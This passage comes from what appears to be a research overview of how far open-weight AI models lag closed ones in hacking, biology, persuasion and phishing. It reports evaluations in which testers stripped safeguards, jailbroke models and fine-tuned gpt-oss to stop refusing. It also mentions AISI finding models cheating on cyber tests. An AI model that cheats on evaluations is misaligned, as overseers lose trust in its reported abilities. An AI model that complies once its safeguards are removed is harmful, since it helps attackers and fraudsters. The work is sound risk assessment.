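| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
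| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4.5 to 5 months |

The results on the new ranges also show that open-weight models don't always lag further on long attacks than on single tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind frontier models on these ranges as GLM-5.2 had been on single tasks.

By December, though, Mythos 5 was no longer the best closed model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the hardest range in every completed run, using routes AISI had not built into it. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On this range, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight model AISI has tested is as wide as possible.

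Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, also found a large jump between those OpenAI models. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on the hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

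AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's closed frontier during 2027, according to Faisal.

### Safeguards during the tests

The testers switched off many of the closed models' protections. For its capability scores, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, but left refusal training in place. UK AISI and CAISI also disabled the system-level safeguards of the American models they compared with Kimi K3. In its December tests, AISI ran Mythos 5 and the three OpenAI models with safeguards disabled.

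CAISI tested the open-weight models as released, with whatever refusal training their developers had given them. Refusals probably made little difference to their scores, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only occasionally in AISI's July tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in December.

The closed models' scores therefore don't show what an attacker could get by simply signing up for them.

AISI also says its July setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. An attacker might make that effort, so the lag could be somewhat shorter in practice.

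Cheating is another problem with hacking tests, and AISI has reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If some models cheat more than others and the testers miss it, the scores will misstate the gap, in a direction that is hard to predict.

### What the simulated networks lack

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. It also has a deliberately built path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself when directed to and given network access.

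The newer ranges are more realistic, and in some runs Kimi K3.1 Pro worked around their antivirus software. But the ranges still have no security staff who respond to an attack, and no cloud services, which many companies depend on. Both versions of Doing Life have attack routes planted in them. Zero Energy doesn't, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start there.

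These success rates probably overstate how often the models would succeed against a well-defended company. The effect on the gap is less clear, because open-weight and closed models both benefit from the missing defences. Active defenders might widen the gap if the stronger model is also better at avoiding detection, or they might stop both models early and make them look equal. None of these tests can show which would happen.

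### What the attempts cost

In July, the open-weight models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. AISI compared each with a closed model of similar ability, first on a full 100-million-token run of a cyber range and then on the single tasks that both models solved every time:

| Model | Full range run | Average per single task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
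| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |

Low prices can partly make up for low reliability, because an attacker can afford more attempts. About 70 range runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5, but the extra runs don't help if V4 Pro always gets stuck at the same step.

The successful Kimi K3.1 Pro runs in December cost about $42 each. If the failed runs cost as much, counting them brings the cost per success to about $140 on Doing Life, where three in ten attempts worked, and about $420 on the advanced version. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. An attacker who could use Astra without restrictions would get a far more capable model for a similar amount of money.

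These are prices for using a model on somebody else's servers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and K3.1 Pro is in the same class, so almost nobody could run either at home. The lags in this section, like the headline figures for general ability, are for large models.

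## The gap in biology and chemistry

A hacking test can prove what a model can do, because the model either breaks into the simulated network or doesn't. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so testers mostly ask models difficult questions about laboratory work and grade the answers. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. How much this lag matters for misuse depends on how well good answers predict what somebody could do with them.

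Most of the evidence is about biology. Chemistry is usually covered with it, either in tests with questions on both or in company safety policies that put the two in one category.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing an open-weight model only as released is a mistake, because a determined attacker would retrain it first. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, relevant data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing.

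The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not publish the weights of either version.

For biology, the closed model used for comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, which represented the most anyone could get out of o3 by defeating its safeguards. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

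On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, and scored lower on the other three. Zhang puts o3 ahead by 1.2 points on the tacit knowledge test, presumably against another version of gpt-oss, but either way the two were practically level on that test. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Since o3 had come out in April 2025, the lag was about four months.

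The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, but often not by much. Kimi K2 was about as good on tacit knowledge, DeepSeek R1 was slightly worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and all three rivals were within the margin of error of gpt-oss on long written answers. gpt-oss was clearly ahead only on a new troubleshooting test. Without the extra training and the browser, gpt-oss had an open-weight rival at or near its level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of this conclusion.

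OpenAI stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the study's design mostly supports it. The researchers gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the other open-weight models, so the study probably understates what those models could do and overstates how much gpt-oss added. o3 got no comparable training in biology either, so the tie between it and gpt-oss is less certain.

At least one closed model of the time was more worrying than o3. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below that level.

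### The hacking half of the study

Retraining improved gpt-oss's hacking much less. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and gpt-oss stayed below o3 on the puzzles whatever the researchers tried. Neither model succeeded on five simulated networks without hints.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In hacking there were no refusals to remove, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of attempts. The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. These weaknesses affect any long task the model works on independently, and hacking practice did not fix them. Other ways to draw out more ability, such as having the model choose between several next actions, added at most four percentage points.

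Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. These results are now badly out of date, because within a year Kimi K3 had completed a whole attack on AISI's simulated company network.

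### How later open-weight models compare

Newer open-weight models, some from the same developers, have also overtaken the ones in the study. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, beat GPT-5, which was itself newer than o3, on many well-known reasoning tests. Moonshot followed Kimi K2 with K2.5 in January 2026, and later with K3 and K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. The best of these models probably also beat o3 in biology, though general scores can't prove it.

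The gpt-oss models have become part of the baseline for other releases. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compares its Code World Model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick on biology and chemistry, and finds that it performs at or below their level. This is a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk, but small increases can add up over many releases, so Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

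The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons). It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, so the hacking comparison between the two is less certain.

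SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Someone intent on misuse may well get more help from a model that is a few months behind but answers everything than from a more capable one that keeps refusing.

Other open-weight models refuse more often than GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's test, but even the most cautious one refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions in SecureBio's refusal test. The most cautious closed model refused nearly all of them. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Closed models differ widely, though, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions in SecureBio's test. The open-weight figures are for models as released, before anyone has removed their refusals.

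### Good answers and useful help

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks models to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test takes this form because exam-style questions miss troubleshooting, a major part of laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

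By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's biologists also worked with a version of the model that had no safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says this version gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

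An expert can supply that judgement, but a novice may not know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer, or be able to carry out a right one. Unlike test scores, uplift trials can measure these abilities.

### What the trials found

In most published trials, people work at a computer. RAND, a research institute, asked participants to write a plan for an attack, OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4, and Anthropic tested biologists with its own models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult test questions and programming tasks.

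Two of the six trials took place in real laboratories. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small one in 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). All six compared people who had access to AI models with people who had only the internet or other ordinary resources.

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Effect of having a model |
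| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | 36 experts, students and novices | written plans | minimal, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | written plans | accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with PhDs | written plans | average score of 0.64 against 0.37, significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | questions and programming | 4.16 times as accurate, significant |
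| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | laboratory | slight improvement, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | laboratory | 1.42 times as successful, not significant |

The large effect in Zhang and colleagues' study has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with or without models. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

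With models, the novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the result less impressive. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices failed to use good answers even when they only had to submit them.

The benefit was much smaller in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 has an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a quarter worse to more than two and a half times as well. The trial therefore did not establish whether the models helped. Wrong answers delayed some participants, and many lacked the basic skills to act on correct ones.

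Both results may already understate what newer models can do. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and the effects in the written trials have grown since 2024. RAND's participants also met refusals, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. But even in Anthropic's 2026 trial, graders did not consider the best plan fully workable.

None of the six trials gives a separate result for a named open-weight model. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial could switch between o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Claude models and others, so how much each one contributed is unknown. Meta says it ran a trial of its open-weight Llama 4 with novices, but it has not published the results.

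The gap in uplift is therefore unmeasured. The best open-weight models now exceed the mid-2025 closed models in general ability, so a novice using one would probably gain at least as much on computer tasks as Zhang and colleagues' participants did. This inference doesn't extend to small models, because they are especially weak on factual knowledge, and biology requires a lot of it.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models, most of which were closed and had safeguards. So in mid-2025, someone who wanted this kind of information often did not need an open-weight model to get it.

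### Why close scores can hide a large gap

According to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), Epoch AI found that companies rely mainly on three biology tests and described two of them as "now largely saturated". A test is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything on it correctly, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

This effect can be strong. If two models are 400 points apart on CAISI's scale, the stronger one scores 34% on a test where the weaker one scores 5%, but only 99.5% on a test where the weaker one scores 95%, so they look nearly equal on the easier test. Mistakes in the answer key make the easier test even less informative, because they can lower the stronger model's score by as much as its greater ability raises it.

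Harder tests still show differences between the models. On World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5 from earlier in the year. The tie between gpt-oss and o3 also deserves some weight, because SecureBio's four tests were not close to saturated in 2025.

But a harder written test still leaves out the physical work. Suppose someone needs both the right knowledge and the skill to carry it out, and has a 5% chance of doing the physical work correctly. If a weaker model supplies the right knowledge 90% of the time and a stronger one 95% of the time, the overall chances of success are 4.5% and 4.75%. If the stronger model could also coach the person well enough to raise the 5% to 10%, the overall chance would double to 9.5%. A written test doesn't measure this advantage, so similar scores might mean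 that the two models are equally useful, or only that they are equal in the knowledge it tests.

### Repeated tries without a checker

In hacking, an attacker can often have a model try many times and keep the attempt that works, because a program can test each one. A program can't test most biological advice, so even if the model produces many answers, someone still has to know which to trust.

One substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and choose the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on the tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and the scores did not improve. Voting in this way removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

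Properly checking a model's answer would take an experiment, which requires time, materials and skills that novices lack. Developers can train a model on questions whose answers they already know, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but that doesn't help a user judge a new answer. The low price of open-weight models therefore helps a misuser less in biology than in hacking, where it pays for more attempts.

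The same problem could widen the gap between open-weight and closed models. Anyone who can run experiments and keep the results private can train on data that others lack. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary AI in biology.

### Whether knowledge is the limit

The case for concern about open-weight models starts with developers' warnings about their own closed models. OpenAI has treated its strongest models as potentially able to help novices since ChatGPT Agent. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed both closed models in general ability, and anyone with the right hardware can run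 it without refusals. If the warnings were justified, open-weight models are now probably at or near the level that prompted them. But being unable to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists, and a model with greater general ability isn't necessarily better at biology.

The opposing view is that information was never the main obstacle, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which chatbots don't supply. NTI still considers the gap between what AI can do on a computer and in a physical laboratory a significant constraint. The large laboratory trial supports this view for novices, who achieved far less with the models' help in the laboratory than other novices had achieved on computer-based tasks.

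It supports the view less well for people who already have some training. They can spot a bad answer and follow a good one, and in OpenAI's trial the biologists gained more than the students, though neither gain was significant. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of AI help for such people. There are far fewer of them than novices, but they are the most likely to be held back only by missing knowledge, and a model a few months behind the frontier may be able to supply it.

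A frontier model's advantage would matter most to novices if the model became much better at guiding someone through physical work. A trial could measure that advantage by giving one group an open-weight model and another group a closed model in the same laboratory, but nobody has published such a trial.

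## The gap in persuasion, disinformation and phishing text

A scam email is ready to use as soon as a model has written it, whereas biological advice still has to be carried out in a laboratory. The gap therefore depends on whether a better model writes noticeably more effective text or quality levels off once the text is fluent and on topic. For short messages, quality seems to level off, and small open-weight models were already close to that level in 2024. In conversations, the best closed models were still ahead in 2025, mostly because of how their developers had trained them.

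Some studies measure whether a text seems human-written, some whether it changes opinions, and some whether people click on a link. None measures votes changed or money lost, and a model could improve on any of these measures without causing more harm.

### Single messages

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of model sizes. The researchers had 24 models argue for ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. Twenty-two were open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and two were closed frontier models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers gave all the open-weight models the same basic training in following instructions, so that they differed mainly in size. Most of the 25,982 US adults in the study read a message of about 200 words,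 while a control group read nothing. Each participant then rated their agreement with one of the positions from 0 to 100.

A message from a typical model raised agreement by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. If one model has k times as many parameters as another, the fitted curve predicts that it will be more persuasive by

1.26 × ln(k) points

A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds about 2.9 points, whether from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion.

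Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This understates the difference on the curve, where a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half the average effect. The direct comparisons support the conclusion better. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. But the curve predicts a 4.7-point difference between a model of that size and one with 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for the closed models. Either Qwen did unusually well for its size, or the comparison was too imprecise to detect a real difference.

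Their analysis of why larger models did better is stronger evidence for a ceiling. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer significantly predicted its persuasiveness. Length, reading level, and moral or emotional language didn't predict it either. The small models were less persuasive largely because some of their messages were incoherent, strayed off topic or argued for the wrong side.

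The two closed models had perfect scores for completing the task, so they couldn't become more persuasive by improving on it. Today's small open-weight models are far better than those of 2024 and presumably write a coherent 200-word argument nearly every time, so they should also score close to perfect. But the researchers had not planned the task-completion analysis in advance, and they warn that it can't establish cause. No model, open-weight or closed, wrote significantly more persuasive messages than people did.

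### Passing as human

A disinformation campaign may need text that seems to come from ordinary people more than it needs good arguments. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell the output of nine open-weight and four closed models from human writing. The models wrote news stories, account biographies, social media posts and replies about two invented events, a politician accused of misusing campaign funds and a changed election date. For each kind of text, participants saw 15 items from one model mixed with 15 written by people, and guessed which were which. The study had 2,340 participants, all in the UK.

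In early 2024, open-weight models were not behind closed ones at writing text that passed for human. Participants took text from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B for human writing 62% of the time, the highest rate of any model. Google's closed Gemini 1.0 Pro came next with 59%. Several open-weight models with only 2 to 7 billion parameters were comparable to GPT-4, even though the researchers ran most of them in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy.

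Most models did worst on the changed election date, where the text had to sound local to London. Participants took it for human writing 44% of the time on average, compared with 48% to 53% for the stories about the politician. Models may know too little about particular places to write convincingly about them, or the result may reflect who judged these texts, since they all lived in London and had a different mix of political views. The study can't separate these explanations.

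Passing as human is also a modest achievement. A post can look perfectly authentic and still convince nobody.

### Conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested persuasion through conversation. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement before and after. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

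The researchers estimated separately how much model size, further training and prompting contributed. For the training, they built a "reward model" that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, and used it to choose among several candidate replies at each turn.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
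| Reward model, with open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with closed models | 0.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Adapting the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Among the closed models, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted them by only 8.6 points. OpenAI changed the training between the two versions, which made GPT-4o more persuasive by a larger margin than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

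The small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 6 points by itself and about 9 with the reward model, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Closed models gained much less from the reward model, so further training narrowed the gap in this case.

However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, so the result doesn't show how persuasive a small model can be without help from a closed one. The newer GPT-4o was also still well ahead.

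Prompting, by contrast, put the strongest models further ahead. The prompt to use facts and evidence was the best of the eight that the researchers tried, but it helped the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more than it helped the older GPT-4o. Small models may also be worse at following such instructions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, adjusted its persuasive language less well than larger ones when told to.

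The same prompt made the models less accurate. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

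### Newer frontier models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven more recent models, all closed, in August and November 2025. The 19,145 American participants discussed either the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. On tuition, the chatbots tested in August raised the share of people who agreed with them by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The format may explain part of the chatbots' advantage, because the video lasted under a minute and couldn't answer objections.

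In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All four were frontier models, so general ability is a poor guide to persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues also tried the same prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to use facts and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
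| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with one prompt and the least persuasive with the other. These estimates are uncertain by several points, but GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with the prompt in August. One possible reason is that GPT-5, when left to choose its own approach, often urged people to take a specific action, such as signing a petition. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging, whereas citing sources and numbers made no clear difference.

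If a prompt can reverse the persuasiveness ranking of closed models, it could do the same for a closed and an open-weight model. A comparison that uses only one prompt is therefore weak evidence of which is more persuasive. No published trial seems to compare open-weight and closed models from 2026.

### Phishing emails

A phishing email tries to get the reader to click a harmful link or give away a password. Spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient. Researchers can measure how well it works by sending harmless imitations and counting clicks, a measure closer to real harm than an opinion survey.

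Three trials compared AI-written emails with the work of human experts. The earliest, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had 112 participants and used GPT-4. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an AI system researched 101 volunteers online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to them. The largest, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested 7,741 employees of a German university. Its tailored emails came only from open-weight models run on the researchers' own computers. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked.

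| Trial | AI emails | Expert-written emails | Ordinary phishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 10.0% | 24.2% | 4.1% |

The human emails in the two studies were not comparable, so the results don't show that closed models caught up with human experts in 2024 while open-weight models were still far behind in 2026. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the experts wrote a single email for their whole group of about 25 people, while the AI tailored each of its emails. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the expert wrote a separate email to each of 100 people.

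The recipients also differed. Heiding and colleagues had told their volunteers to expect marketing emails, whereas the German university had just warned its staff to expect phishing. With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 71%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, so it isn't new evidence about 2026 models.

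In Czybik and colleagues' study, tailoring raised the click rate by roughly half among staff with public information online, from about 7% for a generic email written by GPT-4o. Czybik and colleagues say that tailoring almost tripled the rate, but they compare it with the 3.7% rate for everyone who got the generic email. That overstates the effect, because most of those recipients had no public information online, and such staff clicked less.

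The smaller open-weight models often failed to write well-structured emails until the researchers trained them further. This fits the finding that weaker models write less effective political messages mainly when they fail to do the task properly. The tailored emails cost about three cents each, while the human expert spent seven minutes on each one. An attacker might accept a lower click rate at that price.

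### Comparing models on phishing

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) is unusual in giving click rates for several models in one trial. In the trial, 108 older volunteers each received up to three emails, and 12 clicked. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok 3 from 83, and Claude 1 from 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 got none.

Meta and DeepSeek both publish open-weight models, yet their models' results were at opposite ends of the range. The samples are too small to rank the models, since a result of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%, about the rate for Meta's models. The emails also used different templates, and one offering free coffee may work better than others.

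The gap is clearer for fake websites. In *PhishGen* (2026), 61 people rated phishing sites that AI models had built. Sites from commercial models averaged 2.64, compared with 1.84 for open-source models and 1.66 for models without safeguards. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. A convincing website needs working code and a believable design as well as fluent text, so a weaker model has more ways to fail. The ratings don't measure how many passwords the sites would have collected.

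A stronger model might also make better use of personal details. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working Americans rated emails that GPT-4o had written with four increasing amounts of information about their jobs. With each increase, the emails became 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that someone would say they'd click rose by 28%. Going from the least to the most information added about 7 points and roughly doubled the odds. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to an email made people suspicious.

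Something similar may have happened in the German trial. Staff with the most public information clicked on tailored emails about half as often as the others. The models reused less of what they had found about these people, which may have made the emails less specific, though well-known academics may also just be warier. A model that picked the right details could do better. Francia and colleagues tested only one model, and their participants knew the emails were fake, so the study can't show how much better.

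### Where stronger models may still help

A better model could matter for researching a target. Heiding and colleagues' system, which used GPT-4o for this research, produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of participants and inaccurate ones for 4%. Czybik and colleagues found their open-weight models' profiles generally plausible, but the models sometimes mixed up people with similar names. No study seems to have compared both kinds of model on the same people. Small open-weight models have also become much better at using tools since these trials, so any difference may have shrunk.

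Long conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks winning someone's trust before steering them into a fake investment. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and building trust, which is mostly text conversation. In the study, 22 people chatted for a week with two partners they thought were human, one of which was an AI. They trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators.

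This result shows that a model can do the job, but not that the job requires a frontier model. The safeguards on closed models may not offer much protection here either. Three widely used content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, because friendly messages look harmless until somebody asks for money. Political persuasion also gets through, since Chen and colleagues' chatbots argued for the assigned position in nearly every conversation. A misuser has less reason to turn to an open-weight model when a closed one will comply.

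Running a whole campaign without supervision would be harder still, because the model would have to choose targets, keep many false identities consistent and change its approach when something failed. Small differences in reliability could add up over weeks, as they do in long hacking attacks. But a fraudster can tolerate more failures than a hacker, because losing one conversation doesn't end the others. No published trial has compared open-weight and closed models on a task like this.

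Less common languages are also largely untested. Heiding and Lermen used only English prompts and list this as a limitation. Small models' weakness on factual knowledge may be worse for places and cultures that appear rarely in their training data. If so, the gap would be wider for scams in languages with few speakers than the English results suggest.

### Distribution and audience

Critics of the concern about AI propaganda argue that an influence operation depends more on reaching people than on the quality of its text. Williams and colleagues cite Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election. Its posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about whether they had any effect, and better writing might not have changed that.

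Getting people's attention is an even bigger obstacle for persuasive chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with an AI. They call this "a critical bottleneck". A frontier model that shifts opinions by 12 points instead of 9 has little influence if hardly anyone talks to it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the gap between models matters much for influence operations, but a weaker reason to dismiss AI propaganda altogether, because cheap text can replace much of the staff such an agency needs. Open-weight models can already supply that text, and a more capable closed model wouldn't bring the agency a larger audience.

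The reply applies less to fraud, where a few victims can be enough. But scammers also have to get their messages delivered. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's spam filter to let all their emails through, and several email programs blocked early versions of Heiding and colleagues' ordinary phishing email. The click rates in these trials therefore don't account for filtering, which real attackers face whichever model they use.

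## What prompts and output constraints change

A misuser can use prompts to get past a model's refusals or to get better work from a model that already complies. With an open-weight model, the misuser can remove the refusals instead, so whether prompting narrows the gap depends mostly on how it affects the quality of the work.

### How often GLM-5.2 refuses

Many people run an open-weight model exactly as its developer released it, so its refusals still apply to them. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests it had written, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, both as written and with a public jailbreak added. CAISI chose the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model it tested.

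CAISI ran ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, each for up to 300 turns, and recorded how far each model got before it stopped helping or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, and CAISI concludes that its safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits.

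On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 refused less often than the American models and gave more detailed answers, but it answered less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this test measures willingness to answer rather than ability.

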